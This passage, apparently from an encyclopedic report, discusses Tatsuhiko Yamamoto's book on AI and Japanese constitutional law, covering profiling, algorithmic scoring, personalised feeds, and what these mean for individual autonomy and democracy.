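# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's "The Paradox of 'Hyper-Individualism'" on AI and the Japanese constitution

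## The book and the individual that Japan's constitution assumes

*The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism"* (2023) is a Japanese book on artificial intelligence and constitutional law by Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University's law school in Tokyo. Liberal constitutions, including Japan's, assume an individual who forms judgments, changes them on reflection and acts on them. Yamamoto examines what happens to that individual when companies use AI to sort people and choose what each of them sees.

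Yamamoto uses "hyper-individualism" (超個人主義, *chō-kojinshugi*) to describe the individual's apparent triumph when AI tailors each person's surroundings to their data. The paradox is that this tailoring can weaken the self-governing individual on whom the constitution relies.

### The book and its author

The Tokyo publisher Kobundo released the 363-page book in November 2023. A Science Council of Japan profile of Yamamoto gives its full English title as *The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism": A Constitutional Warning to the AI Society*. Kobundo's summary opens with the question of whether the individual, democracy and the state are all coming to an end. It then describes threats that are hard to recognise as threats, such as a "freedom" that people receive in exchange for being surveilled and profiled.

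The National Diet Library's entry for the book lists an introduction, "The Digitising World and the Constitution", and Part I, "The Fiction of Individualism in Digital Society", which has three chapters. The first, "The Personalised Environment", has the paradox of "hyper-individualism" in its subtitle. The second is about how "self-determination" changes in a big-data society, and the third is about the future of bodily freedom as the digital and physical worlds merge. The book presumably has further parts, and Kobundo's mention of democracy and the state suggests what they cover, but the entry doesn't list their titles or where the essays first appeared.

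An essay with the same title as the first chapter appeared as chapter 3 of Matsuo, Inatani and colleagues' *Architecture and Law*, a collection published by Kobundo in February 2017. "Architecture" there means the design of physical or digital surroundings to steer what people do. The central idea is therefore more than five years older than ChatGPT, though the matching titles don't show how much Yamamoto rewrote for 2023. The subtitle ends in a question mark in both versions, but the title of Yamamoto's book does not.

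Yamamoto studied law at Keio and taught at Toin University of Yokohama before returning to Keio (Keio University, 2019). His earlier books include *Thoughts on Privacy Rights* and *Scary Big Data*, both listed under English titles in the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto*. He also edited the 473-page *AI and the Constitution* (2018) and wrote its opening chapters. It is the fullest guide to the constitutional thinking behind the later book, but this report treats the two works separately.

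Besides his scholarship, Yamamoto has chaired a communications ministry working group on the integrity of information online and a Digital Agency study group on international data governance, and has sat on official committees on AI governance and digital platforms. The warning in the subtitle therefore comes from someone who has spent years helping ministries decide how to handle the technology. Akemi Yokota, an administrative lawyer then at Chiba University, reviewed the 2018 volume at length in *Public Law for Controlling Efficiency and Economic Rationality "in Moderation"* (2019). Yokota found the volume equally distant from people who only promote AI and people who only raise alarms about it, and treated the phrase "in moderation" as the key to the whole.

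### Article 13 and the autonomous person

Article 13 of Japan's constitution begins, "All of the people shall be respected as individuals." Its second sentence makes the people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness the supreme consideration in lawmaking and government, so long as it does not interfere with the public welfare.

This leaves open what respecting someone as an individual requires. One answer comes from a 2013 Supreme Court decision that Yamamoto highlights in *Is a Constitution-Compatible AI Society Possible?*, a set of slides for a government panel. The court struck down an inheritance rule that disadvantaged children born outside marriage. It reasoned that respecting the child as an individual means the law may not make a child worse off for something the child had no chance to choose or correct. This matters for AI because a system that predicts how people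 will behave may draw on facts that they could not choose or correct.

As Yokota explains, Yamamoto's *AI and the Constitution* divides the principle of respect for the individual into four layers. The bottom layer is human dignity. The second is respect for the individual in a narrow sense, meaning freedom from the hold of the group, so that each person counts equally as a person. The third is autonomy: people have the capacity to govern themselves, and others must let them design their own lives without orders from anyone. The top layer is diversity, which Yamamoto treats as the outcome of people designing their own lives. He treats dignity as the precondition and places the core of the principle in the two middle layers. A society could therefore have great variety, with everyone watching and buying different things, and still fail to meet the principle if its people had not designed their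 lives themselves.

Koji Sato, an emeritus professor at Kyoto University, has given the most systematic Japanese account of autonomy as the basis of rights. He argues for a "right to personal autonomy" (人格的自律権). On this view, people have rights because each person is the author of their own life, and particular rights, such as privacy, protect the conditions for remaining its author. Akira Watabe (2024), reviewing *Constitutionalism and Human Rights* for the finance ministry's magazine, quotes the constitutional scholar Tsunemasa Arikawa's judgment that Sato used this one concept to unite the theory of rights with the theory of government, and built a system more solid than any other in present-day Japan.

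In a constitutional system where the other rights get their purpose from autonomy, a technology that erodes autonomy also undermines those rights. The harm would be more limited if autonomy were only one value among many.

Keigo Komamura, a constitutional scholar at Keio, objected to the completeness of Sato's system. Komamura gave a paper looking back on Sato's theory, subtitled "The Constitution and Its Outside", at a 2015 meeting of the Japan Public Law Association. In the discussion, Komamura said that a comprehensive constitutional theory needs to keep a "crack" or an "outside" within it, and that human rights are that crack. Komamura argued that "nation" and "community" are closed terms, while "person" and "individual" allow for a meeting with someone as yet unknown. A theory that explains everything by one story, even that of popular self-government, therefore leaves no place for the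 stranger. The objection was friendly, as Komamura would accept ninety per cent of Sato's theory and wanted the other ten per cent to show where the cracks are.

Sato replied eight years later. Sato's *Constitutionalism and Human Rights* (2023) came out in the same month as Yamamoto's book, from the publisher Yuhikaku, and Sato gave a growing sense of owing Komamura an answer as the main reason for publishing it. Watabe lists the four points to which Sato responds. One is Komamura's description of the theory as a "constitution as microcosm". Another is why Sato should speak, in connection with popular sovereignty, of people sharing a "narrative" that makes an autonomous life possible. Then there is the question why Sato insists so strongly on "personality" and personal autonomy at all. The last is the most searching, philosophically: can a person be both the author of his or her own life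 and the autonomous being of Sato's theory, or do the two come apart? (An author, after all, may write a life with very little self-government in it.)

Sato kept using this vocabulary. Watabe remarks that words like "morality", "personality" and "narrative" easily arouse some aversion in Japan, and reads Sato as holding that people can work towards a society in which they live together, each in their own way, only by arguing in these terms. Autonomy therefore remains central for both scholars, but they disagree about how much of the constitution it should explain.

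Yamamoto is personally close to Komamura. In *Dedication*, written for Komamura's retirement from Keio, Yamamoto (2026) calls him a "platform" on which pupils and colleagues met other people and other worlds, and apologises for presuming to use the word.

*AI and the Constitution* also addresses whether real people are as autonomous as the law assumes. Fumiko Kudo, who wrote the chapter on elections, called the "strong individual", who can weigh information and know where their own happiness lies, a legal fiction. Kudo argued that because this fiction departs from natural fact, lawmakers have to build institutions that sustain it, and that this takes more effort as technology erodes the conditions for independent judgment. The title of Part I of Yamamoto's 2023 book also contains the word "fiction".

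### A constitution addressed to the state

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act requires a government agency to give reasons when it rejects an application. In one of Yamamoto's imagined cases, a bank rejects a loan application based on an AI prediction and gives no reasons. Lawyers developed constitutions to restrain public power, so they can draw on centuries of thought about government agencies, but the bank is a private company.

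In February 2024, Yamamoto gave lectures to cybersecurity specialists and others, which were printed in Wakabayashi and Yamamoto's *Cybersecurity and Democracy*. Yamamoto said that a constitution is basically a law for dealing with the state, and asked what constitutional lawyers should do if platform companies are becoming more powerful than the state. The worry dated from the pandemic, when Yamamoto sat on the expert panel for Japan's contact-tracing app. Code for Japan, a civic technology group, had begun building the app, but Google and Apple then restricted the software it needed to national health authorities and allowed each country only one app. From the panel, Yamamoto saw the government have to reorganise the project at short notice to meet the two companies' conditions.

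Other scholars have taken up the same problem under the name "digital constitutionalism", the attempt to apply constitutional limits and rights to digital power, including the power of private companies. In *Digital Constitutionalism and Japanese Constitutional Law Studies* (2023), Kento Yamamoto, a different scholar from Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, restates the traditional understanding of constitutional law and then describes how digital technology has changed the conditions in which that law operates. The first change listed is that the technology strengthens the state, so the older danger of state power remains.

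Recent political events also help explain why people in Japan tend to see the constitution as a limit on the state. *Introduction: "We, the Japanese People"* (2016), a preface that follows the text of Article 13, describes how Shinzo Abe's cabinet reinterpreted the pacifist Article 9 in 2014 to permit collective self-defence. Crowds gathered around parliament and across the country to call for the protection of "constitutionalism", a word that mostly scholars had used until then.

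Yamamoto thinks this picture is correct but one-sided. Yokota reports that in the preface to *AI and the Constitution*, Yamamoto complained that the Japanese public associates the constitution with Article 9, or with a law that restrains the government. People overlook that it also obliges the state to act, so that constitutional principles hold in the market as well. On this reading, a parliament that lets companies sort people by methods nobody can question may be failing in a duty, even if no official has acted against anyone.

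The duty works through ordinary legislation. Yamamoto regards some statutes as laws that put the constitution into effect, and the 2018 volume discusses several candidates: competition law against dominant platforms that gather personal data, a right to move one's data from one company to another, and "information banks", services that release a person's data only to recipients that person would accept. The constitution therefore applies to companies only indirectly. This is a real limitation for someone an AI system has rejected, because Article 13 helps that person against the company only as far as lawmakers have turned it into rules, and its two sentences give lawmakers little guidance on how far to go.

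Yokota discussed the volume with a study group of political scientists and administrative lawyers, who had a more basic doubt. They said that the public sphere and the free market of ideas the contributors want to defend are ideals, that most of the examples are American, and that the ideals may never have described Japan. Yokota found this the most troubling of the criticisms. Yokota's answer was that the group's own debates kept returning to how a society ought to receive and use what AI produces, which is a question about values, and constitutional lawyers have long experience with such questions. This is a fair reply to the charge of idealism, but it does less to show that these particular ideals suit Japan.

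### Profiling, scoring and recommendation

The argument uses three technical terms. The first is profiling, which means using data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour. Yamamoto (2017), in *Legal Issues of Profiling*, starts from the definition in the European Union's data protection regulation, which covers the automatic processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. For example, a television broadcaster that stores what a household watches can work out its tastes with high accuracy, and may be able to work out its members' beliefs. In 2017 Japan's communications ministry told broadcasters to take care not to infer such sensitive facts from viewing records. Yamamoto (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection in the Age of AI*, describes this as arguably Japan's first rule on profiling. It is also a small example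 of the state acting to protect a constitutional principle in a market.

Profiling is one step in a cycle that Yamamoto laid out in the 2018 volume. Companies or agencies first collect data on very large numbers of people. Software then searches the data for correlations that no human would have noticed. Profiling is the next step, in which the software applies those patterns to one person's data to produce a prediction. Someone uses the prediction and afterwards checks how accurate it was, which yields more data.

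Scoring is profiling that produces a rating, which someone uses to make a decision about the person. In the imagined bank example, a thirty-year-old man applies online for a loan to start a business. Software predicts his creditworthiness and how likely he is to repay, and the bank refuses the loan.

A recommendation system's prediction determines what a person sees. A reader opens three baseball stories in a news app one evening, and the next morning baseball is at the top of the screen. Nobody has refused the reader anything, and most people would call the service personal. Yamamoto (2017), in *The Conflict Between Individualism and Segmentism*, objected to that word because such software places people in groups and treats them according to what is probable for the group. Yamamoto proposed that lawyers say "segmentization" instead of "personalization" when discussing profiling.

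## How recommendation and scoring weaken the individual

The baseball fan with the news app has suffered no loss that a court would recognise, so Yamamoto's criticism of such services begins with how the software represents the person. The first two chapters of the 2023 book cover this subject, and Yamamoto has also argued the point in the 2017 article on segments, a 2019 interview about hiring and a 2025 dialogue with an advertising executive.

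### Predictions that influence their own results

A recommendation service records what people do, infers what they like and arranges the screen to match. It then checks the inference against what they choose from that screen, even though the arrangement has already influenced those choices.

Suppose the app shows ten stories each morning. After the reader opens three baseball stories, it gives baseball eight of the ten places. Even someone with no preference, tapping at random, would now open baseball stories four times out of five, and the app would record a strong interest in baseball. The following week it might give baseball nine places, and its prediction would seem even more accurate. The reader might have cared about a school closing nearby, but the app never showed that story, so it has no record of the interest.

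Engineers can reduce this error by showing some stories at random and comparing how often people open each kind. But this better estimate of a reader's taste still relies on taps, which record what caught someone's eye that morning. It doesn't account for the ability of the autonomous individual in constitutional theory to examine their own tastes and decide to change them.

In the 2017 article, Yamamoto finds a theoretical conflict between personalisation and the principle of respect for individuals, while granting that personalisation seems to serve that principle. People can easily take personalisation for respect because the selection draws on each reader's own conduct, two neighbours get different front pages, and nobody orders them to read anything.

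Yamamoto explained the conflict in the 2019 interview, for the personnel magazine *Works*. Because the software predicts from groups, however fine, it can only predict that "people in this segment will probably do this". The prediction describes a "data double" (データ的分身), and there is always a gap between the double and the living person. More data cannot close the gap completely, because some relevant information is off limits. Yamamoto's example is conversation in the office toilets, where colleagues may say what they really think of their boss but privacy rules out recording.

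Yamamoto thinks AI mainly threatens freedom from the group and autonomy, the middle two of the four layers of respect for the individual. He compares sorting people into segments with the old status society, in which a farmer's child had to become a farmer. In both cases, someone else uses a person's group to decide what that person is likely to be, though segments are much less rigid than status groups and a person can move between them without knowing it.

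### Who decides to let the algorithm decide?

In *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"*, Yamamoto and Nagai (2025) discussed how recommendations affect choice. Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to recommend whatever gets a click. Yamamoto compared the user to Pavlov's dog, with the recommendation as stimulus and the click as reflex, and described self-determination as "hacked from the outside".

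The analogy to a reflex seems too strong, since people scroll past much of what they are shown. It is easier to defend the claim that a system can influence someone's choice without giving them a reason to think about. Yamamoto's *Manipulation and Speech*, an article from February 2026, addresses whether an AI recommendation system's output counts as "speech" at all. It discusses the American legal scholar David Strauss's persuasion principle, under which the state may not suppress speech for fear that it will persuade people. That principle makes most sense for speech that works by persuading.

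Seiji Nagai, an executive at the advertising company Dentsu, replied that nobody can sort through all the information now available, and that some people think following an algorithm fitted to them leads to fewer mistakes and makes decisions much easier. Yamamoto accepted that nobody can track every use of their data, and expected "hybrid" decisions in which people leave part of the judgment to AI. But he argued that the person must decide which part. Otherwise, people would have no theoretical basis for resisting an algorithm that decided for them in the name of social efficiency, or of a "self" that AI had defined.

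This test helps separate tailoring that supports choice from tailoring that replaces it. Someone who asks an app for vegetarian recipes has set the aim and left the search to the software, while the news reader never set an aim. But the test is easier to pass than it looks, because a company could claim that everyone who taps "agree" has decided to hand over the choice. That decision would mean little unless people also knew what they had handed over and could take it back.

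Yamamoto raises a further difficulty in slides on information diets. The right to pursue happiness in Article 13 may well protect a person's freedom to consume whatever information they like, and as much of it as they like, so a reader who wants nothing but baseball would be exercising a constitutional freedom. In the same slides, he quotes a 1989 Supreme Court judgment which held that access to varied opinions and information is indispensable for forming and developing one's own thought and personality. The two principles are compatible if the reader can easily reach other stories and chooses not to. But the app's records may look the same for that reader as for one who never saw the alternatives.

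Yamamoto's second reason for keeping self-determination is privacy. In his slides on the subject, he starts from a world in which people are constantly connected. People who wanted to relax unobserved used to go to their rooms, and could soundproof the walls if they were still worried. Now someone who secretly watches a video there necessarily shares that fact with the streaming company. Privacy therefore means choosing who receives the data, and it depends on systems that make the recipients respect that choice. People who give up choosing let others decide what stays private in their lives.

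In the dialogue, Yamamoto was nevertheless more relaxed about using viewing data to target advertisements than about using it to recommend content. This distinction is surprising, since advertisements are also meant to influence choices. The conversation, with an advertising executive, first ran as advertising on a business website, so it may not be the best guide to Yamamoto's settled view.

### Applicant X

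Recommendation affects what people see, and scoring affects what others let them do. Yamamoto illustrates scoring with a story in the undated slides for the communications ministry.

X, a fourth-year university student, applies to Y, a telecommunications company that uses AI to predict applicants' suitability. Y rejects X. After learning that the system also looks at information from outside the application form, such as social media, X wonders whether the reason was being "friends" with a civic activist or having "liked" a photograph of a foreign dissident some years ago. X takes a job in a fast-food restaurant, applies again the next year and is rejected again. Two other companies that use the same system also reject X. When X asks Y how the AI reaches its decisions, Y refuses to explain, calling the process a trade secret.

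X drifts between low-paid jobs at employers that don't use such systems, and studies business independently. At thirty, X applies for a loan to start a company, and the bank, which also relies on AI, refuses without giving reasons. The years of low-paid work may have counted against X, but X cannot tell.

Over the next few years every organisation with such a system turns X away, and X comes to feel inferior. Many others are in the same position, and together they form what Yamamoto calls a virtual slum. X has heard that contact with them on social media lowers a person's rating further, so X avoids them. Then an organisation that monitors its users' health through their daily records tells X that they seem depressed and should take care, and X loses the will to go on.

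The story is invented and its ending is melodramatic, but the mechanism is plausible. In the same issue of *Works*, Ayumi Yamori of the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu pointed out that lenders, landlords and employers have mostly judged people by separate standards. Someone turned down by a bank could still find a job, which would then improve their credit. If lenders, landlords and employers all relied on a common score, one low rating could count against a person with all three. Yamori's team estimated that 340 to 540 million people in the G20 countries could fall into a virtual slum. Yamori called the figure a hypothesis, and it is better read as an estimate of how many people might be exposed than as a forecast.

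Yamamoto's real-world example was Sesame Credit, part of the Alibaba group in China, which rated people on a scale up to 950 using payment records, assets and social media friendships. While chairing Keio University's 2019 roundtable *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking*, Yamamoto warned of the "negative spiral" that follows a low score. X's case does not require a national score, only that several employers buy the same software and that the results of one rejection become data for the next decision.

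### What the rating does to X

Yamamoto's slides list the objections in brief notes. The first is headed with a question about people on a conveyor belt. Respecting someone as an individual takes time and money because somebody has to look at their case, whereas efficiency favours rules fixed in advance.

Yamamoto concedes a good deal to those who favor using AI in hiring. A recruiter with thousands of forms gets tired, as Yamamoto observed in the *Works* interview, and different recruiters apply different standards. AI could help them notice abilities they would have missed, and could show applicants strengths they didn't know they had. Human recruiters may not have given X individual attention either.

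In *Society 5.0 and Governance without Personality*, Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio, makes the wider case for such systems. Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's name for a future in which cyberspace and physical space merge. Ohya sees its central idea as treating people less as agents who decide and more as objects that systems observe. This could save resources and keep services running in a pandemic. But he also notes that lying, leniency and disobedience had a certain legitimacy when law governed people by addressing them as agents, and a lenient recruiter might have helped X.

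Yamamoto next objects that X has no chance to answer. In the slides, he calls X's decline absurd, as in Kafka, and borrows the internet scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's image of a prison named probability. He also mentions the loss of "performance", which he connects with the modern idea of the person. He seems to mean that people become who they are partly by presenting themselves to others. A candidate who knows what an interviewer values can try to show it, or decide not to. X doesn't know the system's criteria, so X can neither perform for it nor learn from failing.

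In the interview Yamamoto argued that human decisions are less opaque because a rejected applicant can usually guess what a recruiter disliked, such as a clumsy answer on the form or a poor manner at the interview. This seems too generous to recruiters, since the guess may be wrong and few employers explain themselves. Investigators can also test software by submitting the same application twice with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a person. Satoshi Hara, an AI researcher at Osaka University interviewed for the same issue, described methods that show which items influenced a decision. An employer who learned that the system relied on applicants' childhood sports would know to stop using it. In 2019 Hara thought such methods were more useful to developers than to a person trying to contest a decision.

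The better argument against the machine is its scale. A prejudiced manager at Y would have kept X out of one job, and X could still have tried B and C. Because all three use the same system, its mistake about X is repeated across much of the job market.

### Bound by the past and by the group

An AI system predicts from records, so X's past goes on affecting X's chances. Yamamoto cites two Japanese decisions against this. The first, from 1994, concerned *Gyakuten* ("Reversal"), a non-fiction book that gave the real name of a man who had been imprisoned after a fight in Okinawa in which an American soldier died. The man had since built a new life in Tokyo, where people did not know about his record. The Supreme Court upheld an award of damages against the author because someone who has served a sentence has an interest in not having their rehabilitation disturbed. Yamamoto suggests that this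 interest may be a freedom to start life again, and argues from it that people need to be released from the stigma of old data.

The case suits Yamamoto's purpose partly because the defendant was a private author, not the state. But the author had told the public about the conviction, while a bank that consults a file tells nobody and has a legitimate interest in whether a borrower will repay. A court would have to extend the principle a long way to cover X's case.

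The second authority is the 2013 inheritance decision, which held that the law may not disadvantage children for something they could not choose or correct. This fits a rating that marks someone down for their parents' address. It fits the photograph less well, because X chose to "like" it, though X could not correct any effect of doing so without knowing whether there was one. Yamamoto's argument is strongest if the inability to correct is enough by itself, but the court was dealing with a status fixed at birth.

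The last objection is discrimination, which Article 14 of the constitution forbids. Software may treat a group badly because the data contain too few of its members or record past prejudice. Yamamoto refers here to *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The court ruled against him, allowing judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine a sentence. It also required written warnings, including one about studies that questioned whether such tools rate minority offenders too high.

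Yamamoto also asks whether AI creates a new kind of discrimination, against people it sorts into an "inferior" segment. These people need not share a race, a religion or any other trait they would recognise, which makes it harder for them to complain together. It also makes a legal claim harder, because any lender must treat some applicants as worse risks than others.

### Remedies and the demand for more data

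Yamamoto argues that lawmakers should weigh the accuracy of AI ratings against constitutional values, and accept some worse predictions, rather than ban the ratings. They could prohibit the use of certain information even when it helps to predict. They could also require what Yamamoto calls algorithmic affirmative action, an adjustment that corrects for disadvantage.

At the Keio University roundtable, Hiromi Arai, a researcher at the RIKEN institute, described a possible adjustment. The designer of a system that selects applicants can limit gender's influence to a certain range, then have the system find the best candidates within that limit. Arai added that engineers should not choose such goals alone. Yamamoto concluded that designing AI involves policy judgments.

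For people like X, Yamamoto wants due process, a procedure that guards against an absurd downfall. The slides cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model. They also cite *Loomis*, but with a question mark, which is fair because Loomis lost. In the *Works* interview, Yamamoto said companies would have to tell people in advance why they use AI, which data it uses and how the data is weighted. Afterwards, they would have to explain how the AI reached a result and who is responsible. X could then point out where the data double was wrong.

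Kenjiro Murakami, who runs the news-technology company Spectee, told *Works* that AI is useful for vague cases in which people cannot state the rule. If a company had to state every ground for a decision, he said, an ordinary program would do. His argument counts against demanding a complete account of the model. But X could manage with much less, such as being told that the system had counted the years of casual work.

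The remedies also conflict. A system with little information about X will rely more heavily on the group, and a fairer one might need to know why X took those jobs. Even Arai's limit on the influence of gender requires someone to know the applicants' gender, at least for testing. In the slides, Yamamoto asks whether "fair and accurate" prediction leads to zero privacy, and compares gaps in the data to unequal votes. People who are under-represented in the data may suffer for it, but they can become better represented only by giving up privacy. In the interview, Yamamoto advised resisting the temptation of "More Data", which increases the risk to privacy and makes the black box more opaque. This advice sets priorities more than it resolves the conflict, and some people will receive less accurate ratings because of it.

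Yamamoto therefore wants to rethink the right to privacy as well. Constitutional scholars in Japan have mostly understood it as a right to control information about oneself. In a 2020 dialogue with Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional scholar at Kyoto University, Yamamoto acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never used that phrase and that scholars were increasingly critical of it. Sogabe denies that such control is a basic right. Kunifumi Saito's *"Autonomy" and "Trust" in Privacy* proposes supplementing the right to control with a principle of trust, which would protect less intimate information between private parties and so help to prevent harm to autonomy. This would help X, who needs the job and so cannot easily refuse consent, because the company would have a duty to handle the data loyally whatever X had agreed to.

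### European and Japanese rules on profiling

The EU has gone further than Japan in turning these ideas into law. Article 8 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and Yamamoto describes the GDPR as legislation that gives effect to that article. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

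Because of the word "solely", a company can avoid the rule if an employee really does make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score.

Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information that came into force in April 2022 forbade companies to use personal information in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts, and made it easier for people to demand that a company stop using their data. They did not add a general right like the one in Article 22. In its guidelines, the data protection commission also expects companies that analyse people's behaviour to describe the purpose clearly enough for those people to foresee the analysis.

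In the EU, X could therefore ask the bank for a human review and dispute the result. Under the Japanese amendments, X might learn beforehand that the bank would analyse the data, and in some circumstances might make the bank stop using it. Even then, the bank would have no duty to reconsider the loan.

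## How personalised feeds and platform power affect democracy

The 1989 Supreme Court judgment that Yamamoto quotes on information diets arose from a lawyer's attempt to take notes in a courtroom. The court reasoned that people need access to varied opinions both for their own development and for democracy, which depends on the free circulation of ideas. In the February 2024 lecture, Yamamoto used the passage to connect self-determination with politics. If voters cannot inspect the software that selects what they read, it is harder to treat an election result as their own judgment, even if the count is accurate.

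Of the 2023 book's known chapter titles, only the one on the paradox of personalisation matches these arguments. Kobundo's summary shows that the book also discusses democracy and the state, but the arguments about elections come from Yamamoto's slides for the communications ministry, and those about free speech and platform power come from the lecture.

### Filter bubbles and group polarisation

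The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for an information environment narrowed by personalised selection. Fujio Toriumi, a computational social scientist at the University of Tokyo who works with Yamamoto, explained the problem at an October 2023 discussion there, published as *AI and Law*. News sites recommend stories that will interest a reader, but these may not be the stories the reader needs. Some readers get celebrity and sports news but no politics, while others get dubious stories and drift into conspiracy theories. In the short term nobody complains, because the reader is satisfied and the company gets its income.

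These readers pose different problems for democracy, since one knows little about politics and the other holds strong views based on bad information. Yamamoto's slides pair the filter bubble with group polarisation, in which people who mostly hear from those who agree with them tend to adopt more extreme views. An opponent of a new tax who meets only other opponents will hear fresh arguments against it and none in its favour. A narrow feed does not always have this effect, since someone who sees only baseball will miss the tax debate without becoming more extreme about it.

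In the lecture, Yamamoto said that competition for attention inevitably produces filter bubbles. Two remarks at the Tokyo discussion suggest that it doesn't always, because variety sometimes keeps an audience better. Kim Hang, a historian of political thought at Yonsei University in Seoul, attributed TikTok's rapid growth partly to recommending content across a user's various interests while its rivals kept narrowing them. Toriumi added that people who listen only to their favourite songs leave music services sooner, so the services have a reason to suggest unfamiliar ones.

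Students often ask Yamamoto what is wrong with being surrounded by things they like. He answers with a story about his master's thesis on genetic privacy, which began when he happened to see a book about genes in a shop. His supervisor scolded him for choosing a subject so far from constitutional law. A feed based on his record as a law student would probably not have shown him the book. The story illustrates well what an individual can lose, but it offers little evidence on whether voters become more divided.

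### Elections without a common audience

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described a digital version of gerrymandering, the practice of redrawing electoral districts to favour a party. During the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers later estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes. Zittrain asked what would happen if the company showed such a reminder only to people who, judging by their data, would support its preferred candidate.

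The company would have skewed the election even though everyone who responded to the reminder voted freely and the reminder contained nothing false. Outsiders might not notice, because each user sees only their own screen. Zittrain's case is hypothetical, but it shows a power over elections that laws against bribery or lying don't cover.

Yamamoto's slides also mention that elections are run as marketing, with politicians as the product, and that this separates elections from government. Suppose a candidate promises cheaper petrol to commuters and a stricter climate policy to students, and neither group sees the other's advertisement. If the candidate wins, they have a majority but no clear mandate, because their voters never judged the same programme. Candidates have always adjusted their speeches to the audience, but a reporter could attend both meetings and compare them, which is harder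 to do with personalised advertisements.

The lecture's example is Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy accused of using Facebook data in the 2016 US election to find people who were easily taken in by false news and show them more of it. The accusation is about what the firm tried to do, not whether it changed many votes.

This part of the slides also includes Yamamoto's comparison of gaps in data to unequal votes. Japanese readers know about unequal votes from a long series of lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court found the lower house districts to be in a "state of unconstitutionality", because a vote in the smallest district had more than twice the weight of one in the largest. Similarly, people who leave few records have little influence on software that learns from records.

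This matters most when governments use the software. George Shishido, a constitutional scholar at the University of Tokyo, warned in the 2023 discussion that local officials who don't understand an AI system might grant one person a benefit and refuse another with no reason beyond the system's output. Courts can compare the populations of two districts, but nobody knows how much data a citizen ought to contribute.

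### Experiments on feeds and AI persuasion

In the discussion after Yamamoto's lecture, a speaker identified only as a constitutional scholar conceded that the evidence of harm was incomplete. Later experiments support some parts of the argument better than others.

In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave some people balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones. The slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on people's policy views. This is strong evidence against the assumption that filter bubbles quickly polarise the people in them, though years of slanted viewing might have more influence than the brief exposure tested here.

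*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hostile posts. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users had their feeds reordered by a browser extension. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts up for some people and down for others. Feelings about the other party became colder in the first group and warmer in the second, by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared this to about three years of change in the United States. Together with the YouTube result, this suggests that hostile content may matter more than one-sided content, which fits Yamamoto's criticism of the attention economy better than his criticism of filter bubbles.

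Personalised persuasion is also less powerful than one might expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models in conversations with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, while extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

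The company that trains a model may therefore have more political influence than anyone who only holds a file on each voter. This weakens the link between profiling and manipulation, but it gives more reason to worry about the power of the companies that train models. In the 2026 abstract of *Constitutional Law, "Faith", and Science*, Yamamoto also suggests that generative AI may create "ultimate filter bubbles" by offering emotional comfort in place of evidence. Experiments based on a single conversation can't settle how talking to a comforting chatbot every day affects someone, and none of the three studies was about Japanese voters.

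### The attention economy and the marketplace of ideas

Lawyers often defend free speech by comparing public debate to a market. They argue that harmful ideas will lose support if people can answer them, so the government need not decide which ideas are good. This defence assumes that speakers compete to be convincing.

Yamamoto argues that posts on social media compete mainly for attention, which platforms sell to advertisers. Anyone with a phone can join in, and a post that makes people angry can earn more than a true one. After the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, some people spread false information to make money from views. Someone could answer each false post, as the marketplace-of-ideas theory recommends, but the answer might reach far fewer people.

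Yamamoto describes users as a "captive audience", a phrase he takes from Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University. The phrase recalls the case of an Osaka lawyer who sued the city over advertisements played in its trains and lost in the Supreme Court. A passenger cannot get off between stations, but a phone user can stop scrolling, so the comparison works only if the app's design makes stopping hard. As an example, Yamamoto admits that he sometimes opens TikTok and finds that more than half an hour has gone by.

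Commercial television also sells attention, but Japanese broadcasters need licences, and the Broadcasting Act requires them to be politically fair and not to distort the facts. Newspapers benefit from cheap postal rates and from an exception to competition law that allows fixed retail prices. Yamamoto mentions these measures in reply to journalists who want the state to do nothing. They are his best evidence because they show that the Japanese marketplace of ideas has long depended on rules that help varied information reach people. Rules for platforms would continue that practice, though particular rules could still violate freedom of speech.

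A philosopher at the discussion was less sure that the problem is new. Yamamoto had compared platforms to the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, and the philosopher pointed out that Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer discussed the same myth in a 1947 book attacking American mass culture. Critics have made similar complaints about popular media ever since. A constitutional scholar replied that shops have always guessed what customers want, but that software can now be used to profile a person's mental state and deliberately trigger a reaction. The scholar granted that there was no ideal earlier period to return to, because elites had dominated debate before the internet.

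### Leviathan and Behemoth

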